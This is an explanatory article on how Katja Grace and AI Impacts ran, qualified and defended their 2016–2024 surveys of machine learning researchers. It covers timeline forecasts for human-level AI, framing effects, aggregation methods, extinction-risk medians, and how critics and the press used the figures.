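# How Katja Grace and AI Impacts Have Defended and Qualified Their Surveys of AI Researchers

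## The 2016 survey and its authors' first warnings, 2016–2018

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will outperform people and how good or bad the results could be. Katja Grace has led all four rounds so far, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She is the lead researcher of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the long-term effects of human-level AI and writes for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, started AI Impacts in 2014 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The surveys became famous for an estimated date for human-level AI and a median estimate of a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both go back to 2016, as do many of the authors' reservations about them.

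Grace worked on the 2016 survey with John Salvatier, also of AI Impacts, and with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They aimed to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 of these researchers, and 352 (21%) responded, according to their 2018 journal article, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and each person saw a random part of it. It covered human-level AI, the chance of explosive progress afterwards, particular jobs, 32 narrower tasks such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay, the long-run good or harm to humanity, and the value of AI safety research.

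### Two definitions and two ways of asking

The 2016 survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This condition appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, but people tend to omit it when they quote the dates. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had set a lower bar, defining HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Other things being equal, the new definition should therefore have produced later dates.

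A smaller group of respondents answered questions about jobs first. They estimated when machines could replace a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace, and estimated when that would happen. After that, they estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition, too, was based on feasibility.

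Each group was divided again between two ways of framing the question. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said in how many years the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each of three future dates. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same probability curve under either framing. The dates were 10, 20 and 50 years away for jobs, but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes the difference to a typo. The journal paper lists 10, 25 and 50, which does not match the questionnaire.

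### How the authors built the aggregate forecast

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose a respondent answers that the chance of HLMI will reach 10% in 15 years, 50% in 40 years and 90% in 100 years. Her answers give three points on a graph of cumulative probability against time. The authors then fitted a smooth curve to her points using the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. They chose the two numbers that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and her three answers. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass exactly through all three points. It also approaches 100% eventually, whatever her answers, so a respondent who suspects that HLMI may never arrive can only be represented as expecting it very late.

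Once every respondent had a curve, the authors averaged them, year by year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability on person *i*'s curve that HLMI exists *t* years from now, then with *N* people the aggregate forecast is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

A date produced this way may not match anyone's view. If one person puts the chance of HLMI by 2061 at 10% and another puts it at 90%, the aggregate is 50%, so 2061 becomes the headline date even though neither thinks the odds are even. Similarly, if one person in ten is certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the other nine are certain it won't, the aggregate chance of HLMI by then is 10%.

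The aggregate forecast is easy to mistake for the typical respondent's view. The 2016 aggregate gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, but the median respondent under the fixed-years framing gave it a 1% chance within ten years, and the median respondent under the fixed-probabilities framing expected the chance to reach 10% in 15 years. A minority with very early forecasts seems to account for most of the aggregate's 10%. The raw answers contradict Scott Alexander's reading of the survey on his blog Slate Star Codex, which was that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance within ten years. Alexander disclosed that the lead author was his girlfriend, but his review still criticized the survey.

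The 5% risk figure is a median. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. For each outcome, the authors reported the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If three people answer 0%, 5% and 40%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15%. If the 40% rises to 90%, the median stays at 5%. The 5% figure is therefore an answer that a respondent could have given, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents were. The five medians (20% extremely good, 25% good, 20% neutral, 10% bad, 5% extremely bad) add up to 80%. They don't have to add up to 100%, because each comes from a separate ranking of answers.

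### The 2016 results

The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, that is, by 2061. For FAOL the corresponding figure was 122 years, or 2138, which the authors rounded to 120 in their abstract. The simple medians, with no curve-fitting, show how much depended on the wording:

| Median answers in 2016 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
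| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 3% |

The table shows two framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by seemingly unimportant changes in how a question is asked. Asking by way of occupations moved the even-odds date from 40 years to 90. In the HLMI column, people asked to name a year for even odds said 40 years, while people asked for the probability at 40 years said 30%.

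Individual forecasts varied widely. Alexander pointed out that several respondents were practically certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Forecasts differed more by geography than by anything else the survey measured. The aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years among people who had taken their undergraduate degrees in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76. Citation counts and seniority did not predict a researcher's forecast. The regional groups are small (68 people for Asia, 64 for North America), but a 44-year difference is hard to attribute to chance. The place of a first degree is also a rough stand-in for origin, since many of the Asian graduates now work elsewhere.

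The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the respondents' region did. Respondents from Asian universities put FAOL 104 years away, about 74 years later than those asked about HLMI put that milestone. North American respondents put FAOL 169 years away. The gap between the two questions appeared in both regions, whatever its cause.

### Grace's post of June 2017

The sharpest early criticism of the dates came from Grace herself. In June 2017, shortly after the preprint appeared, she wrote in *Some survey results!* that FAOL is "logically required to be before HLMI, and yet it is predicted much later." Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The chance of FAOL by any given year must therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet the respondents' median chance of HLMI within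 20 years was a thousand times their median chance of FAOL. They even expected HLMI before the automation of their own job, giving a median of 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researchers.

Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the difference must come from the questions. Alexander later suggested in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that many respondents had never considered the matter in these terms and made up an opinion on the spot. People who build vision systems or robot arms have no particular reason to keep a forecast ready for the end of all human labor. His explanation seems plausible, but it is a guess about what respondents were thinking, and it does not help in choosing between the two dates. Grace, Stewart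 and colleagues (2024) still found a gap in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Grace also warned that readers could misread the paper's timeline, which mixes milestones from three sets of questions, as showing that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics research. She wrote that "the '-er' is all-important" in "AI researcher", because the survey listed it as an occupation, with everything the job involves, and listed mathematics research as the narrow task of proving publishable theorems.

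Grace thought it "worthy of special note" when a group of scientists gives its own project a 5% chance of outcomes near human extinction. In the same sentence she conceded that the number might not be so surprising and "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something." She did not say what misuse she had in mind. One possibility is that people who rarely deal with small probabilities write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and would as readily have written 1% if they had thought about the difference. The 2016 data could not settle this, because respondents saw only one version of the question. Grace returned to the doubt in later years.

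Grace was less guarded about AI safety. The survey asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. She reported that two thirds of respondents thought the argument raised a problem of at least moderate importance, and a third thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as others in the field. She called this "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on than others, so respondents supported the premises more than they supported dropping other work.

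The post, but not the paper, also reported that more than half of respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would come. The actual answers varied so widely that many of these guesses were wrong.

### What the journal paper concedes

Grace and her co-authors say less about this in the paper. In the main text they call FAOL a "logically similar question" and note that its forecasts were much later, but they don't remark that the order is impossible. The abstract gives the 45-year and 120-year forecasts in one sentence, without comment. Part of the reason may be that the blunter remarks were Grace's own. On the survey's web page, AI Impacts notes that the opinions there are hers and not necessarily the group's.

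In an appendix, Grace and colleagues discuss whether to ask about fixed years or fixed probabilities. They write that the two framings are logically equivalent, but that respondents answered them differently in all the prediction questions and in pilot studies. Psychologists who study forecasting had found the same effect and had no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate. "Thus we simply average over the two framings," the authors write. This is a fair way to avoid choosing, but it makes the 45-year figure a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree, and averaging would cancel the error only if the two framings happened to err by similar amounts in opposite directions. The authors did not average the dates for HLMI and FAOL, which differed by more. AI Impacts has kept all the framings in later surveys because the answers proved so sensitive to them.

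The paper became more careful between drafts about whom its respondents represented. In preprint, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) claimed a "larger and more representative sample of AI experts than any study to date". By 2018 the researchers had reduced this to a "large, representative sample" and added the caveat that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning and not necessarily AI as a whole. To test how much this mattered, they compared their results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which asked a nearly identical HLMI question and got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. Their own comparable figure was 2057. The dates are close, but the comparison covers only one question under one framing (fixed probabilities, which tends to give earlier dates), and it doesn't test the 5% figure.

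The authors also worried about non-response bias, which arises when people who skip a survey hold different views from those who answer. Researchers with strong opinions might be keener to take part, so the authors kept the survey short and confidential and left its subject out of the invitation. They also looked up public information on the respondents and on 399 randomly chosen researchers who had not replied, and judged the differences small. Some were not that small. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations, compared with 2,741 for respondents, and had spent 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6. This probably matters little for the HLMI date, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates people gave. The paper contains no such test for the risk question. The authors concede that they could not rule out bias from things they did not measure, which would include how much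 a person already worried about AI.

Grace and colleagues themselves ask whether AI researchers can foresee AI progress at all, citing Philip Tetlock's long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They see reason for hope because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and because pooled forecasts tend to beat those of a randomly picked individual. Neither reason shows that these respondents forecast well, but Grace and colleagues also point out that many of the 32 narrow tasks were predicted to be achieved within a decade, so those forecasts could be checked by then.

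Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts six and a half years later. He counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved, while the median forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, and shifting all their dates by a factor of 1.5 in either direction made the score worse. That supports their sense of the overall pace, but it is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, although Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down made the experts' score somewhat worse. He also doubted whether skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to decades. Alexander was very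 impressed by the 2016 forecasts at first, but became less so when he saw that researchers in the 2022 round had put many of the same tasks about as far in the future as the 2016 respondents had, including some that machines had already done. If "about six years" is just what people say about a problem of middling difficulty, the 2016 respondents may have been lucky in their timing.

### How the press took it

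*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* came 16th in Altmetric's ranking of the most discussed articles of 2017. AI Impacts tracked the coverage in *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* and noted that the 5% chance of catastrophe was "usually described as low". The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated it as relatively good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the likely social upheaval. Axios was among the few outlets to stress the danger.

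The journalists did not have to distort the paper to reach that reading. Its abstract does not mention the 5%, and the body reports the finding under the heading that HLMI is "likely to have positive outcomes but catastrophic risks are possible". Grace's view that one in twenty deserves special note appeared on her blog. Five percent is low for a chance of rain but very high for the end of humanity, so a reader's reaction depends largely on the comparison they have in mind. Both the reassured and the alarmed took the number at face value, but Grace also suggested that respondents may have been careless with small probabilities, which would give both groups reason to doubt it.

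TechRepublic's presentation of the dates was also misleading. It listed two separate takeaways: a 50% chance of AI exceeding humans at all jobs within 45 years, and a 50% chance of AI automating all jobs within 122 years. Both groups of respondents had been told to disregard adoption, so the gap between the dates was not a forecast of slow adoption after invention, though readers could reasonably have taken it for one.

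MIT Technology Review was more suspicious, and raised the theory that "40 years" is a warning sign in any forecast because the forecaster will have retired by roughly then. AI Impacts replied that it had found no evidence for this. The paper's regression supports this reply. If researchers were placing HLMI just after their own retirement, senior researchers should have given earlier dates than junior ones, but they did not.

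## The 2022 survey and the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% extinction risk, 2022–2023

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts ran the survey again with almost the same questions. Katja Grace and her colleague Ben Weinstein-Raun randomly split researchers who had published at NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) or ICML in 2021 between their own survey and another team's. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that they contacted about 4,271 people and got 738 responses, "some partial", a response rate of 17%. The survey closed on 3 August, and Grace published the first results the next day in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), joking that everyone who could vouch for the confidence interval in her cover graph had gone to bed.

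### The dates

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, or by 2059. Grace described this as about eight years shorter than the 45 years in the 2016 survey. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. When Grace and colleagues published the 2022 data in a journal in 2025, they put the date at 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 survey had.

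Grace warned that she had calculated the 37 years "biasedly not including data" on FAOL, which had drawn much later dates in 2016. AI Impacts had not yet analyzed those answers, and expected 37 years to be lower than an overall estimate. The FAOL forecast was 2164, more than 25 years later than the 2016 forecast. Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI had therefore moved earlier in the version of the question used for the headline, but later in the other version.

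The other framing effect also reappeared. People who named a year for each probability produced an aggregate forecast of 29 years, while people who gave a probability for each year produced a forecast of 46 years. That 17-year gap is far bigger than the change since 2016. Grace had already guessed at the cause in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. She suggested that people like to give low probabilities, so they give one for any year they see. But when the question fixes the probability at 90%, she said, they have to name a year, and it feels odd to write "3000".

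Opinion moved more clearly on AI safety. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and the share who wanted "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. In 2016, most respondents thought Stuart Russell's problem of AI systems with slightly wrong goals was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, but in 2022, 60% thought it was at least as valuable.

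### The loss-of-control anomaly

The median respondent again gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents putting the chance at 10% or more and 25% putting it at zero. Grace also pointed out that Baobao Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% with a similar question.

Grace had come to think the phrase "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since respondents might have taken it to mean something well short of extinction. She therefore added two questions for different random groups. The first group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median estimates were 5% and 10%,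 respectively.

No single person could coherently hold both views. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (people could also use it to cause extinction deliberately), so the general risk must be at least as large. Grace called the result "weird" and suggested that it might have arisen just because different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

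The raw numbers support her. People asked for a probability tend to write a round number, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more reaches half. On the "extremely bad" question that share was 48%, and the median was 5%. Mathias Sundin (2023) reported in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the share on the loss-of-control question was exactly half, or 81 of 162 people. AI Impacts gave the median for that question as 10%, so a difference of two percentage points between groups of respondents doubled the median.

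AI Impacts suggested a second possible cause, the representativeness heuristic, which is the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than a vague one because it fits one's picture of how such a thing would happen. Loss of control is the best-known story of how AI could end badly, so respondents may think of it when a question names it but not when asked about "future AI advances". Grace's team asked far more people the same two questions in 2023 and again got medians of 5% and 10%, which suggests that chance doesn't fully explain the difference.

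Grace thought it more important that both medians were "very high". She concluded that the people who answered the old question had not just been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". The new answers make that explanation less likely, but the doubt she raised in 2017 about the misuse of small probabilities applies equally to the new questions. Both new questions also still covered disempowerment along with extinction.

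### Every answer in one picture

In March 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace 2023) plotted every respondent's answer to the "extremely bad" question. Each respondent is a narrow column, divided according to the probabilities they gave to the five outcomes, and the columns are ordered by the probability of the worst outcome. The median of 5% is the answer of the person in the middle of the row. Grace cautioned that it does not mean about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which "would be much less alarming".

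Grace was most struck by the rise in the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 50% or more, from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The median chance given to such outcomes stayed at 5%, but the mean in 2022 was 14%. The median for "extremely good" outcomes halved, from 20% to 10%.

The 3% in 2016 was at most about ten people, but the 9% in 2022 was 50 people out of 559 by Sundin's count, and chance is unlikely to explain a rise that large. The rise does not necessarily mean many researchers changed their minds. The field had grown enormously in between, and most of the 2022 respondents had not answered in 2016.

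### How "half of AI researchers" spread

Two weeks after Grace's post, a simpler version of the result reached a much larger audience in a New York Times essay of 24 March, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They then wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies had been surveyed in 2022, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, repeated the claim in a widely shared talk, *The AI Dilemma*, in his podcast and on NBC. Sundin quotes a version from his website in which humans "go extinct from their inability to control AI."

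On 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark used an asteroid analogy instead of an airplane one in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME. Tegmark (2023) stated twice that half of AI researchers see a risk of 10% or more that AI will wipe out humanity, and linked to AI Impacts' results page both times.

The claim became less accurate with each retelling. The 738 people who had answered any part of the survey were described as 700 people who had answered this question. Authors at two machine learning conferences, including students, were called "top academics" or simply "AI researchers". Tegmark's version and Harris's website mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment.

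The figure of one half comes from the question about loss of control, which Harris's website names. The Times essay and Tegmark's essay instead describe the risk from AI in general. On that question the median was 5%, and most of the people AI Impacts asked gave a number below 10%. The essays' inference would be sound if respondents were perfectly consistent, since anyone who puts the risk from loss of control at 10% must put the total risk at 10% or more.

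### The objections

The technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt checked the survey's raw data and called the claim false. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023), she reported that only 149 people had answered the general extinction question and 162 the one about loss of control. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that the "half of AI researchers" were 81 people. Weiss-Blatt compared this number with the hundreds of thousands of researchers in the field, and she complained that the questions were vaguely worded and had no time limit. She also objected to the authors' ties to effective altruism and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts AI Impacts. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2023), however, Grace described her project as "pretty separate" from the institute.

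Sundin, writing for the news site Warp News that May, divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 invitations and got a response rate of 4%. He accused Harris and the others of choosing whichever question gave the higher risk. The "extremely bad" question had drawn 559 answers, he noted, and 110 of those people gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 50% or more, over twice as many as gave that chance to an extremely bad one. One could as well report, he wrote, that researchers see a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise. (He was joking, but the means for "extremely good" and "on balance good" do add up to 50%.)

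He also thought the airplane comparison was misleading because nobody has a blueprint for the AI in question. He argued that asking today's researchers about it is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This objection is more fundamental than the one about the number of answers. The engineers in the Times essay know their airplane and can point to the parts that might fail, while the survey respondents were judging a technology that did not yet exist.

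### Few answers and few refusals

Grace replied to the small-sample objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written after the 2024 round. She conceded that her 2022 post had been "terse", which may have encouraged misunderstandings. The results page had given medians for the two new questions without the number of respondents, so critics had to find those numbers in the data.

She says the authors show most questions to only a random subset of respondents so that they can ask more questions without making the survey longer. Sundin's 4% therefore counts people who never saw the question as non-responders. If a pollster reaches 1,000 people, asks a random 200 of them about taxes and gets 200 answers, nobody has refused to answer. The relevant rate for 2022 is closer to the overall 17%, which is still low enough to raise worries about who chose to take part.

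With 162 answers split evenly, a random sample has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so "roughly half" is still a fair description of the people who take such a survey. The size of the whole field hardly matters, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many people are in it. Weiss-Blatt's contrast between 81 people and hundreds of thousands is therefore a weaker criticism than her point that the survey covered only two conferences.

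Grace supports the reply with figures from the 2023 survey, in which an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. For 2022, AI Impacts reported only that some of the 738 responses were partial. This leaves the reply incomplete, because people who leave early never see the later questions, and a high answer rate among those who do see them does not account for those who left.

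Grace tested the 2023 medians by supposing that all the missing respondents were in the least worried group, and found that the medians stayed at 5%. The same test changes the 2022 result more. The "extremely bad" question drew 559 answers, so if it was meant for all 738 respondents, as it was for all respondents in 2023, then 179 are missing. If all of them would have answered zero, the share at 10% or more falls from 48% to 36%, and the median could drop below 5%, though it stays above zero. If they were all among the most worried, the share rises to 61%. Neither extreme is likely, since people also abandon surveys because they are busy or bored. But if that many people were missing, the "nearly half" claim depended on their views being similar to those of the people who answered.

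### How much weight Grace gave the survey

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quoted Grace's interview with Filan to show that even the survey's lead author could say little in its favor. Filan had asked whether anyone should pay attention to the results, given how much they varied with the framing and the respondents' region. Weiss-Blatt quoted Grace's answer that noisy things can still be "some good evidence" if one averages them, but left out the sentence before it, in which Grace said that the differences "should undermine our confidence in them quite a lot." The interview also dates from 2021 and is about the 2016 survey.

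Grace gave Filan a reason for running surveys that depends much less on the exact numbers. She said people often want to show that worrying about advanced AI isn't crazy, and it helps to be able to point to a survey of many researchers "instead of pointing to Scott Alexander's blog post" listing several of them. For that purpose, it matters little whether the median is 5% or 10%, or whether 36% or 48% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

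Grace gave her own version of the claim in an essay for TIME a few weeks after Sundin's article. She wrote that she had surveyed "more than 550 AI researchers, and nearly half of them" thought that HLMI, if built, would have at least a 10% chance of an impact that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." This version uses the question with the most answers and keeps its wording and its condition that HLMI exists. However, she introduced it with the sentence "Experts are scared," when the same respondents had, on average, given good outcomes a 50% chance and bad ones 31%.

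## The date for human-level AI: the January 2024 paper and AI Impacts' reanalysis

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran the survey a third time, on a much larger scale. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or one of four venues new to the series: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team promised $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone.

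The forecast dates had moved much earlier in a year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The aggregate forecast, which averages the curves fitted to each person's answers, now gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 survey had. The 50% date for FAOL moved even more, from 2164 to 2116.

The new venues could have caused part of the change, but respondents from the old and new venues differed by only about three months in their HLMI date. On FAOL they differed by six years, which is small compared with the 48-year drop. Other forecasts moved much less. Dates for the 32 repeated narrow tasks came forward by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 survey but two years later than in the 2016 one. The date for a 50% chance had come forward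 by 14 years since 2016.

### Two dates about 70 years apart

The paper's abstract gives both dates, as the 2016 study's abstract did, and joins them with "However". The new paper also adds a subsection on the difference. There, Grace and her coauthors repeat her 2017 objection in milder terms, calling the result "surprising" and writing, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

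They offer some guesses. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or collapses. The FAOL group had also just thought about truck drivers, surgeons and a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations, while the HLMI group, asked about tasks, may not have. Or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

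Fear of disruption would have to be very widespread to add 70 years by itself. The guess about adoption seems more plausible to me, since a "fully automated" occupation sounds like one with no people left in it. But it is based on the authors' experience of testing the questions, and the journal version of October 2025 omits both this guess and the one about physical work. The authors could test the effect of the disruption clause and of the job questions by giving both groups the same preamble.

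In the journal version, Grace and colleagues also report a third way of estimating the date. Respondents stated how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, but it supports the earlier date only weakly. Each respondent extrapolated from a single area, such as speech recognition, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, including work like plumbing.

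### Years against probabilities

The other framing effect was as large as before. People who named a year for each probability produced an aggregate date 17 years away, and people who gave a probability for each year produced one 34 years away. Both figures had fallen by 12 years since 2022, from 29 and 46. This is good evidence that opinion had changed, since the way the question was asked can't have produced the drop. But the drop doesn't help in deciding whether to expect HLMI around 2040 or around 2057. Grace and colleagues again gave the two framings equal weight.

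*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the effect just as clearly in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for a horizon of 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from five years among people who named years to ten among people who gave probabilities.

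### What the narrow band measures

In the paper's graph of the HLMI forecast, the narrow band around the aggregate curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It shows how far the average curve might have shifted if the team had heard from a different sample of similar researchers. A reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

Suppose that half of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question were certain it would exist by 2047, and the other half were certain it would not. The average would be 50%, and the band would run from about 48% to 52%, even though the two halves disagreed completely. With 461 people, the number in the 2022 survey, the band would be about twice as wide, although the disagreement would be the same.

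Grace and colleagues tried to prevent the misreading. They drew a random selection of individual forecasts as thin lines behind the aggregate, and they explained in the caption that the band is thinner than in 2022 because the sample is larger, "not respondents' predictions converging". Grace also wrote in a summary for the AI Impacts blog that "individuals disagreed a lot". Adamczewski accepts that Grace's team read the band correctly but suspects that some casual readers did not. He notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

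### Adamczewski's single curve

Tom Adamczewski, who develops software for building probability distributions, wrote his reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts in December 2024. He replaced the narrow band with a shaded area that holds the middle half of individual forecasts. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, and took the median of the individual curves where the paper takes the mean. The table compares his result with the earlier method, which he recalculated with new code. (His FAOL date comes out at 2110, not 2116.)

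| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The shading is the change Adamczewski is most confident about, and it is the most informative. It covers the middle half of respondents, whose estimates of the chance of full automation run from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A quarter of respondents therefore thought full automation by 2048 was almost impossible, and another quarter thought it more likely than not. Adamczewski stopped at the middle half because wider bands filled so much of the graph that readers could learn little from them.

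He also dropped the gamma curves that the team had used since 2016, because they often fit respondents' answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. By his informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But switching to curves that pass through all three of a person's answers hardly changed the aggregate.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 1%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 95%. The mean is 38% and the median is 10%. For 2100 the same five say 10%, 85%, 95%, 99% and 100%, for a mean of 78% and a median of 95%. A few extreme answers can raise the mean for early dates and lower it for later ones. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are, so it stays low for longer and then climbs more steeply. Adamczewski found this pattern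 for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four occupations in the survey.

The table also shows the effect. On the mean curve, HLMI alone reaches an 80% chance in 2110. The merged curve reaches it in 2103, even though it includes the much later FAOL forecasts. Including those forecasts can only have made the date later, so the switch to the median must have made it earlier.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. The mean lacks this property, and a mean of years is useless here because Grace's team recorded the answer "never" as 100 million years. One such answer in a hundred adds a million years to the average. In the raw FAOL answers, the mean time to a 50% chance is about 784,000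 years, and the median is 70 years.

The median also has a weakness. Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form one big cluster near zero and another near 100%. When opinion splits like this, the median falls in whichever cluster is slightly larger, so a few people changing sides could move it a long way.

### One forecast or two

Adamczewski argues for merging the questions on practical grounds, because readers will remember one number and, if they get two, will pick the one that suits them. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but the preprint they cited gave both dates in its abstract.

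He wants one curve but advises against reducing it to one year. He summarizes it as saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Someone who had read only the survey's estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 would hardly guess that this summary came from the same survey.

A forum post soon reproduced parts of Adamczewski's report under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* and offered a $10,000 bet to people who expected superintelligent AI much sooner. The title is fair to the merged curve, but "longer" depends on giving the FAOL answers half the weight. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two sets count equally. If he had pooled all the answers without resampling, the 50% date would have been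 earlier than 2073.

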